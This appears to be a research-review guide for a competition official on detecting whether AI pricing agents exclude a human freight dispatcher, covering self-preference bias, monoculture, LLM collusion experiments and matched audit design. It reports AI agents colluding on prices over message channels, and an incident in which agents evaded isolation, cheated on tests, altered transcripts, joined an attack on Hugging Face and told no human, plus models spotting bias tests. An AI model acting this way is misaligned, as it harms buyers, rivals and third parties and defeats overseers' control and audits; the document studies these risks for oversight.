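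The closest thing to a replication on recent models suggests that favouritism shrinks when evaluators have more information about a candidate. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Letters by the most favoured model gained an average of 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest average gain fell to 0.12 when they also saw the candidate's CV.

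With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash added 0.22 points to the scores of its own letters and GPT-5-mini added 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 added nothing. Differences this small can still lose someone a job. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model, on top of those who lost them to ordinary noise in the scores.

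Most of this had little to do with a model recognising its own work. Style explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did. The screening models gave higher scores to letters that kept close to the wording of the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, to letters that were easy to read. This puts a dispatcher who writes "can do Tues" at a disadvantage, but she could fix the wording in a minute.

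This experiment used only letters written by models, so it did not test whether recent models still prefer machine-written applications to human ones. Pagan and colleagues expect people who write without AI to face a larger gap, but they base this on Laurito and colleagues and on Xu and colleagues, whose models are older. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* provides limited newer evidence from health care, where people and models rated answers to health questions. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when people rated answers by other people, but only 1.23 times as great when GPT-5 rated answers from its own model family. People can therefore show favouritism too, and replacing a screening model with a person could replace one bias with another.

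A model's choice between applicants can also depend on what they write about AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most of the models tested preferred the other résumés to a sceptical one, even though the sceptical one was professionally written and stressed checking and accountability. The effect was limited compared with that of real differences in qualifications. A shipper's agent might be less likely to choose the dispatcher if she advertises that a person checks every booking.

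These results suggest that favouritism matters most when offers are close. None of the experiments tested a preference for style against a difference in price, so nobody knows how much more an agent would pay for a well-written offer. An official can find out with a matched test, sending requests that are identical except for one feature, in this case who wrote the offer. If the shipper's agent rejects the dispatcher's offer of €1,150 and accepts an insider's at €1,300, style alone is unlikely to be the reason.

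### Agents that sort others into groups

An agent may also treat others differently because of a label. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models give more weight to the opinions of other AI systems. They used 12 open-weight models and nine sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked those questions again, showing the model the same wrong answer from seven other participants.

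The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the seven had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The fall from 13.3% to 11.8% is not statistically significant, so the models gave extra weight to other AI systems without clearly giving less to people. They did give less weight to members of other groups. When the researchers put a model in "Group Blue" and the seven in "Group Green", it followed them in only 4.2% of trials, although the colours meant nothing. When the seven belonged to another family of models, the rate was 6.9%.

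This might hurt the dispatcher if a shipper's agent has records showing that her trucks arrive on time, but several other agents report that they don't. Her objection might not help. When six members of a model's own group gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one, models followed the majority more often than when no one dissented. The average rate across groupings rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, though the rise was smallest where the outsider was a human among AI systems.

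Most of these effects disappeared when the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering. Many current agents reason this way, but their operators may limit the reasoning to save money, so an official should ask how each agent was set up. The experiment also used fairly small and mostly older models. The seven participants were scripted, each trial had a single round, and no one bought or sold anything.

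In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents the roles of pupils at one school and split them into two groups at random. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the seventh option gave both recipients 12 points, and each option below it moved one more point from the second recipient to the first.

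When both recipients were in the same group, the agents' choices were close to the equal split. When only one recipient was in the agent's own group, the average choice was around the fourth option, which gave 15 points to the insider and 9 to the outsider. The agents gained nothing from this. When the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, the average choice returned to the equal split.

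That protection depends on the agent believing it is dealing with a person. Wang and colleagues found that corrupted beliefs about who is human can bring the bias back, and warn that the bias could also return when an agent is unsure. An agent that receives a typed message from the dispatcher may have no reliable way to know whether a person sent it.

The tendency probably comes from the human writing that models learn from. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, praised their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training in how to behave did so.

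The experiments on writing suggest that the dispatcher would do better if she bought an AI agent to write her offers. But the experiments on groups suggest that other agents might then treat hers as a member of a rival group, whereas they would have been fair to a human. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger in a market.

### People who penalise AI

Favouritism also runs the other way. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. In each round the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision. Any difference in treatment therefore came from the label or from how players responded to it, not from how real AI systems bargain.

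In groups that included both players presented as human and players presented as AI, those presented as AI earned about 18% less. They were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. Even in their opening offers, people presented as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Describing the AI as acting for a person made no clear difference, so a firm that sends an agent to bargain may do worse because of this bias. The experiment used a simple game and an online sample from the United States, and people who bargain with agents every day might behave differently.

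An official should keep this in mind when comparing the prices the five agents give each other with the prices they give the dispatcher. If the dispatcher opens with lower offers to agents than she would make to a human, she may get worse deals even though the agents treat everyone alike. Her messages would show these low offers.

### Copies of one model that refuse the same person

Favouritism can do more damage when many firms use the same model. Copies of one model tend to give the same application similar scores, just as they tend to quote similar prices for the same load. When Pagan and colleagues repeated each of their evaluations four times, the scores typically varied by half a point or less. An applicant who falls just below the cutoff at one employer will therefore tend to fall below it at all the others, even though the employers have never been in contact. *Algorithmic Monoculture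 and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the applicants. If they choose independently, an applicant's chance of being turned down by all ten is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they choose the same quarter, and the other 75% get no interviews. Adding more employers would reduce the share of applicants without interviews only if the employers chose independently.

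*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this in a simulated job market. Somewhat more applicants were rejected everywhere when employers all used models from the same company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. These differences were fairly small compared with the effect of every employer using the same model. The simulation did not account for whether applicants suited the job, and some people who are rejected everywhere may be unqualified.

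*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real decisions made by hiring algorithms from the company pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. Whether that is a lot depends on how selective the positions were. If each had accepted a quarter of its applicants independently, about 6% would have been rejected everywhere by chance, but if each had accepted half, only about 0.1% would have been. A further simulation gives stronger evidence, because it found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. The harm may also fall more heavily on some groups, because *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links biases that models share to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

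The same arithmetic could lead an official in the freight case to mistake a run of joint refusals for proof of a conspiracy. Suppose each of the five agents turns down one request in five for ordinary reasons, such as having no truck nearby. If they decide independently, all five will refuse the same request about once in 3,000 times. But if all five run on one model and see the same request, with the same facts about the dispatcher, they could all refuse as often as one time in five without coordinating.

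The official should therefore find out each carrier's model, version and instructions before treating a shared refusal as evidence of coordination. It would then help to give the dispatcher's old requests to a fresh copy of the model with the same instructions but no access to the channel. If the copy also refuses her, the model and its instructions are enough to explain the refusals, although the agents may also have coordinated. If it accepts her, the difference must come from something the original agents had and the copy lacked, such as a list of approved partners, a memory of past dealings or a message from another agent.

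## Judge how readily the agents coordinate

If a fresh copy of the carriers' model accepts requests that the original agents refused, messages between the agents may explain the difference. The official should take this explanation more seriously if such agents readily coordinate without being asked. In experiments they often do, at least on price, but the results vary greatly with their instructions and with whether they can talk to each other.

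### High prices without messages

Economists first studied this with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that competing Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for several periods, then gradually raised them again. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so some doubted that firms would use them.

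Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The agents could not exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

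The researchers compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profit" prompt added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the "sales" prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices settled above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. A carrier could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition law.

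Each unit in this market costs 1 to make, and the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. The sales prompt led to an average price of 1.69, roughly halfway between them. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit prompt with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, so the problem has persisted with better models.

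Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, they rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. The price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore had a small effect on prices. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

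They also told some agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In the freight example, insiders who care little about later months should be quick to cheat on a joint refusal. But these agents charged an average of 1.685, almost exactly what agents with the ordinary sales prompt charged. An official therefore shouldn't assume that a carrier that wants profit soon has an agent that will cheat on a joint refusal.

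Asking the agent is no better. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude or form a cartel, it said it would not.

### What agents do with a channel

The five carriers' agents can talk to each other, so experiments that let agents communicate are a closer match. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports simulated auctions in which three language-model buyers and three language-model sellers traded over eight rounds. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its total profit and a description of a messaging system similar to WhatsApp. The prompt suggested no use for the system and allowed agents to stay silent.

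Many sellers used the system to agree on minimum prices, and some also arranged to take turns. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent told the three sellers to ask 65, 66 and 67, and wrote that this would guarantee three high-priced trades. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored the conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of games in which o3 gave a model's conduct a score of 7 or more.

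| Developer | Model | Games scored 7 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 26 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 62 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 23 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B | 57 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 47 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 36 |
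| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 |

These percentages are a rough guide at best. They depend on the judgment of o3, which was also one of the models tested. Some games included several different models, so a model's score may partly reflect how the others behaved. The prompt also told agents that they were purely "an execution algorithm" and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less careful about the law. The score measures what the agents wrote and did, not how much more buyers paid. Still, the quoted messages are explicit enough to show what the sellers were doing without relying on o3's judgment.

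Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of the channel by running the same market ten times with it and ten times without. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 acted as every buyer and seller. With the channel, the sellers' private reasoning showed more signs of coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and grew more alike.

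The sellers didn't profit from this. The average trade price was $90.52 with the channel and $87.71 without it, but their total profit was $451 with the channel and $613 without it. Both differences are within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the averages imply about 43 trades per session with the channel and 80 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have held out for prices that buyers would not pay. An official who looks only at the prices of completed deals would miss the harm to buyers who went without.

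Pressure from management had a much larger effect. In some sessions, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins, and the average trade price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the price to $86.24 when used alone, but the price was $96.16 when sellers received both the warning and the threat. In the freight case, the carriers' instructions about margins may therefore matter as much as anything in the message logs.

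The same experiment gives little support to a carrier that argues its agent could not have colluded because it runs on a different company's model. A mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average of $89.37, between the averages for groups that used only one of the models. The mixed group also had the highest total profit of the three, though the difference was again within the margin of error.

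Outside these auctions, Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models also colluded through the available means of communication. There is also an anecdote from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one thread urged agents to form cartels, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person wrote it.

### Rivals left out of the deal

Nearly all of these experiments measure harm to buyers. They show much less about harm to rivals such as the dispatcher, who may even benefit at first when the five agents raise their quotes to shippers. Most simulated markets also have a fixed set of sellers who can only choose a price. These sellers cannot refuse to supply a rival, tie up its suppliers or change a protocol, so the experiments cannot show whether agents would do these things.

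The auctions in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* are a partial exception. In some games the sellers could not message each other, so they made private deals with buyers instead. A DeepSeek R1 agent told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for only 14. The auction set each price halfway between the bid and the ask, so the two would trade at 32. The low ask and high bid helped them get matched ahead of other sellers and buyers. A rival seller who asked for 30 could have lost the sale, even though 30 was less than the buyer would pay.

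This is close to exclusion, but it relies on an unusual auction rule. In most markets, a seller that asks for 14 gets 14. The agents found a way to get ahead of other sellers in the queue, and those sellers lost their places, but the agents did not set out to drive anyone from the market.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two of the players shared a secret channel. The pair exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, and every game contained every type of collusive message the researchers searched for. The researchers classified messages by matching word patterns, so they may have misclassified some. The games include only pairs that had accepted the channel, so they show how thoroughly agents use a secret channel once they have it, but not how often agents would refuse one.

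One result suggests that a rival who competes on price can do well. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the sales prompt charged less than the other and earned more. The higher-priced firm could punish its rival only by cutting its own price. The five carriers have other ways to punish a rival, such as refusing to sell it return loads.

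### One person among the agents

The dispatcher quotes her prices by hand, and in theory even one such seller can undermine a cartel of agents. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which sellers offer the same good over many rounds. Costs are zero, prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets the whole sale, with ties split equally. The agents are in equilibrium, so none of them could earn noticeably more by changing its strategy. If six agents all charge 1, each earns an average of 1/6 per round.

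Now a dispatcher replaces one agent, and the other five keep their strategies. The model assumes only that, over time, she earns about as much as she could have by picking the best single price and sticking to it. Economists call this having no regret.

She cannot earn noticeably more than 1/6, because otherwise the agent she replaced could have earned more by playing as she does. It follows that no single price could have earned her more than about 1/6 either. A price of p earns p in every round in which the other five all charge more than p, so for every p,

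p × (share of rounds in which all five charge more than p) ≤ 1/6.

For example, all five can charge more than 1/2 in at most a third of the rounds. Combining these limits for all prices between 0 and 1 gives an average market price of at most (1 + ln 6)/6, or about 0.47. With N sellers who share the profit equally, the limit is (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and about 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the price reaches this limit, so the limit cannot be lowered.

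Buyers gain from the lower price, but the dispatcher does not earn more than the agent did. She may earn much less, depending on how the agents respond to undercutting. If they charge about 1/6 forever, she can charge slightly less, win every sale and earn nearly 1/6, while they earn nothing. If they charge 0 forever, nobody earns anything. An official could see those prices and conclude that competition was healthy, even though the dispatcher was going out of business.

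If M people in the market price by hand, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever strategies the agents use. This limit is 0.74 with two people, 0.41 with three and 0.20 with four.

The result for a single person is more fragile. It can fail if she replaces an agent that earned far more than the others. It also fails if the agents notice that she is human and adapt. They can then keep charging 1 and punish only each other for undercutting. In the simplest version, she charges slightly less than 1 and wins every sale, so she gains enormously and buyers get almost no benefit. Collina and colleagues show that the agents can also adapt so that the price stays high and they keep a share of the profit.

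Real carriers that kept losing every load to the dispatcher would soon look for other ways to deal with her, but sellers in the model can only choose prices. In the model, one seller can also serve the whole market. The dispatcher has a limited number of trucks, so she would put much less pressure on the other carriers' prices.

Laboratory evidence broadly fits the theory. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, and a third in which prices could be lower in markets that mixed people and agents than in markets with only people. An official should therefore find out how many competitors still set prices by hand and how much they could supply.

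### A platform and its sellers

Agents can also disadvantage outsiders when the firms behind them have never competed with each other. Suppose shippers' agents find carriers through an online load board that ranks the quotes. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a similar market with a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent that chooses for buyers. The platform decides how to rank the products, and the sellers decide how much to bid for a prominent place and how hard to tune their descriptions to appeal to AI.

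The shopping agent has several biases, most importantly towards products near the top of the list. Real models do this too. In a test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. The simulated platform and sellers have no information about these biases and use Q-learning over 20,000 rounds to learn what earns them the most.

Affonso measured buyers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the platform learned, this gain fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10%, because better sellers could afford to tune their descriptions more. These two effects add up to a fall of about 17%, but when the platform and the sellers learned at the same time, the gain fell by 37%.

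The two sides made each other's tactics more effective. The platform earned money when a seller that had bid made a sale, so it learned to weight bids heavily in its ranking. This let sellers of poor products buy places near the top, where the agent was most likely to choose them and where a tuned description worked best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. In the freight market, the loser could be a dispatcher who offers a good service but does not pay the load board for a higher place.

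The official should therefore ask how the board ranks its quotes before searching for messages between carriers. When Affonso fixed the platform's ranking, the sellers' tactics still helped buyers even when bids counted for two thirds of the ranking. They became harmful when the ranking ignored quality.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The shopping agent is a formula, not a language model, and it gives position far more weight than quality and price. When Affonso removed the biases, the extra harm from the two sides learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Sellers also could not change their prices. Each learner in the simulation sees recent market-wide averages of bids and tuning, although Affonso describes the platform and sellers as not observing each other.

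Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market. The name is debatable, because members of a cartel have to resist the temptation to undercut each other, whereas here each side does what pays best whatever the other does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research studied the records at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation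 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

This was harm to a third party and not market exclusion, because Hugging Face did not compete with the agents and they were not trying to shut it out. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident is still relevant to the freight case because it shows how agents can organise themselves and how they treat an outsider who is in the way of a shared goal.

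The agents quickly developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

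Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks but might produce useful information for everyone else. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget for its own task, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead.

Volunteers often gave up little in making these sacrifices. Many believed they had already spoiled their own chances, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Another agent abandoned its experiment when it decided the risk to its own task was too great. Even so, the sacrifices cast doubt on the earlier calculation of when an insider would secretly supply the sixth carrier. That calculation assumed that each insider looks after its own profit. If agents sometimes put the group first, a joint refusal could survive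 where the calculation predicts it would collapse.

Very few agents refused to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% soon joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out entirely, and another that avoided the most damaging options but continued to take part. Other agents may have stayed out for different reasons, so the report does not give a rate of refusal.

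No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

The 90% figure does not apply to the five carriers' agents. It covers only those of the tens of thousands of agents launched by OpenAI that had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They had similar tasks and gained nothing from each other's failure, whereas the carriers' agents work for competing firms. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain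 why they were so willing to help each other.

The records are also open to doubt. The investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They checked samples by hand, found errors, and expect that others remain. The agents had also made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts as tests. But the main facts do not depend on subtle readings of the logs, and the investigators traced messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them.

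None of these 1,200 agents came forward, even though many recognised that what they were doing was wrong. In a human conspiracy, an official can hope that someone will have second thoughts and come forward, but an official investigating the five carriers should plan to find the evidence without help from an agent inside the network.

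## Measure how much worse outsiders fare

The dispatcher will struggle to provide evidence too. In *Algorithmic Opacity and Exclusion in Antitrust Law* (2018), Patterson explains that victims of exclusion used to have the evidence themselves. A firm could show that a dominant supplier had refused to deal with it, or ask customers for the rebate terms that kept them loyal to a rival. But when a platform ranks a competitor low in its search results, the cause is often an algorithm that only the platform can inspect. The competitor may then know too little to make an adequate allegation in court, let alone prove it.

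Some victims don't notice a loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in four parallel versions of one market. In two versions, each person's agent ran on either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. When Opus sold an item in one version and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, and the median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred Haiku's results, even after seeing both.

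Nobody was trying to exclude these employees, and the sample was small. But the disadvantage became clear only when Anthropic compared sales of the same item. An official can make a similar comparison with a matched test, sending the five agents the same request once from an insider and once from an outsider.

### A method from studies of hiring

Researchers developed this method to study job discrimination. Employment records can't settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that the records leave out. Some researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews instead, but no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. Correspondence studies avoid both problems by using written applications. British researchers were running such studies by 1970.

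In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names about 15. The researchers had first asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that many people misread. An official needs a similar check, because a request meant to look like an insider's is useless if the agents don't recognise it as one.

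For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 job applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. They identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected about one to be a false alarm. They were unsure whether such evidence could win a discrimination case by itself, but argued that it could help regulators decide which companies to investigate.

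Studies of AI replace the employer with a model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. The newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names. An official should test the version the carriers were using when the dispatcher complained, because an update may have changed the result.

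Sometimes the two texts differ in more than a name, as when the dispatcher writes one request and an AI agent writes the other. The official then needs to know whether the winning request was simply better. To check this in their study of résumés, Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge 30 pairs each, in random order and without knowing who had written what. An official could ask dispatchers from another region to judge freight requests the same way, but would need many of them. With three judges per comparison, Xu and colleagues estimated that one model favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 13 points, but the 95% interval ran from −22 to 47, which is too wide to show which text the model favoured.

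### Designing the test

The official should first define who counts as an outsider. The dispatcher differs from the insiders in being human and in having no access to the channel. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes that negotiation researchers keep an agent the same and vary only whether it faces a human or an AI. The official could add a third sender, an AI agent without access to the channel. If the five treat that agent as badly as they treat the dispatcher, her being human is unlikely to be the reason. The official should settle the definition before seeing any results, to avoid defining outsiders as whoever did badly.

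The next step is to choose an outcome to measure, such as acceptance, price, delay or rank. Acceptance is easy to count but can miss worse treatment. If the five accept every request but answer insiders in a minute and the dispatcher in three hours, the acceptance rates will be equal even though she misses her slots. An official who checks twenty outcomes will probably find a gap in at least one by chance, so it is best to choose one main outcome in advance.

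Acceptance rates are also uninformative when they are close to 0% or 100%. To get around this, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two matched products, one with an extra sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, six kinds of added text won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An official can similarly raise the dispatcher's offer until the five accept her requests as often as insiders'. If she has to offer €1,080 to match an insider's €1,000, being an outsider costs her €80 per hire.

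The official can build the requests from real loads in the dispatcher's records, keeping the route, weight, date, price and wording the same in both versions. If both versions go to a working carrier, they compete for the same truck. To avoid this, the official can send each load only once, choosing at random whether an insider or the dispatcher sends it. The official can also send each version to its own copy of the agents, with both copies starting from the same saved state.

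Negotiations are harder to match because two conversations can diverge after the first reply. To avoid this, *Mind or Message?* (2026) keeps the transcript of a negotiation fixed and changes one other factor. An official could stop a negotiation before the agent's final answer and have copies of the agent continue it, changing only who the other party is.

The official should also randomize the order, so that the insider's version comes first in half the pairs. If the agent chooses from a list, the official should shuffle it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shuffled eight products on a mock shopping page and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each.

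Finally, the official has to decide how many requests to send. If the agents accept about half of all requests, sending 400 from each side gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,600 from each side. The number should stay fixed once the test begins. An official who checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant gap will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time when no gap exists, instead of the intended 5%.

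### A gap of 14 points

Suppose the official sends 400 pairs of requests to hire a truck, 80 to each of the five carriers. The requests go to copies of the agents that still have their memories and a working channel. The agents accept 62% of the insiders' requests and 48% of the dispatcher's, a gap of 14 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this gap would typically vary by chance if the official repeated the test. For two separate groups of 400, it is

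√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.48 × 0.52/400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from 7 to 21 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, but the official can't say with confidence whether the dispatcher's disadvantage is modest or severe.

Comparing the two versions within each pair can give a more precise answer. Suppose the agents accept both versions of 168 requests and refuse both versions of 128. These pairs don't show whom the agents favour. In the other 104 pairs, they accept only the insider's version 80 times and only the dispatcher's 24 times. Fair agents would split these about evenly, and would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a million tests. Gao and colleagues used this method, called McNemar's test. The 95% interval for the gap in acceptance rates now runs from about 9 to 19 points.

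Both calculations assume that the 400 pairs are independent. If the official used only 20 different loads and sent each 20 times, an agent that always gives the same answer to the same request would provide only 20 separate results. The standard error for two separate groups would then be about 16 points, which is larger than the gap. Adding different loads therefore improves the estimate much more than repeating the same ones. Buecheler and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own study, which ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each category.

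The average also doesn't show which carriers are responsible. It would be 14 points if one carrier had a gap of 70 and the other four had none, or if all five had a gap of 14. With 80 pairs per carrier, the standard error of each carrier's gap is about 8 points, so the official would easily detect a gap of 70 but could not be sure of a gap of 14 at any single carrier.

### When the test misleads

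A hidden difference between the requests can create a false gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found this error in their own work. They were testing whether five models treated job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to their names. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had different applications. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the gap was 0.01. In the freight test, the insiders' requests might include more short hauls. The official can check whether the gap shrinks when comparing only short hauls.

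Even the wording needs to match. Buecheler and colleagues had a model rewrite one product description twelve times without changing the facts or the sales claims. GPT-4o treated the claims as worth between 2.3% and 8.0% of the price, depending on the version.

Models' preference for whatever comes first can also distort the result. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. If an official always lists the insider first, this preference alone could produce a gap. Shuffling the order removes the effect from the average but can hide the fact that a model is barely comparing the products. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose the first product about 97% of the time, so with the order shuffled it would choose each product about half the time and look fair. The official should therefore also report the results separately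 for each order.

Agents may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four candidates who were identical except for their names, and the models ranked them all equal every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with only 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. The models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a bias. But a test using otherwise identical candidates could not have revealed a preference.

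Identical requests sent together give an official the cleanest comparison, but they look like a test. It is safer to spread them among ordinary requests, at about the rate the dispatcher normally sends them. If the agents accepted 60% of her test requests but only 48% of similar real ones in the same weeks, they might be recognizing the tests.

If the official finds no gap, they should check that the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial gaps to their rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The official could change some of the dispatcher's acceptances to refusals and see whether the analysis detects the change.

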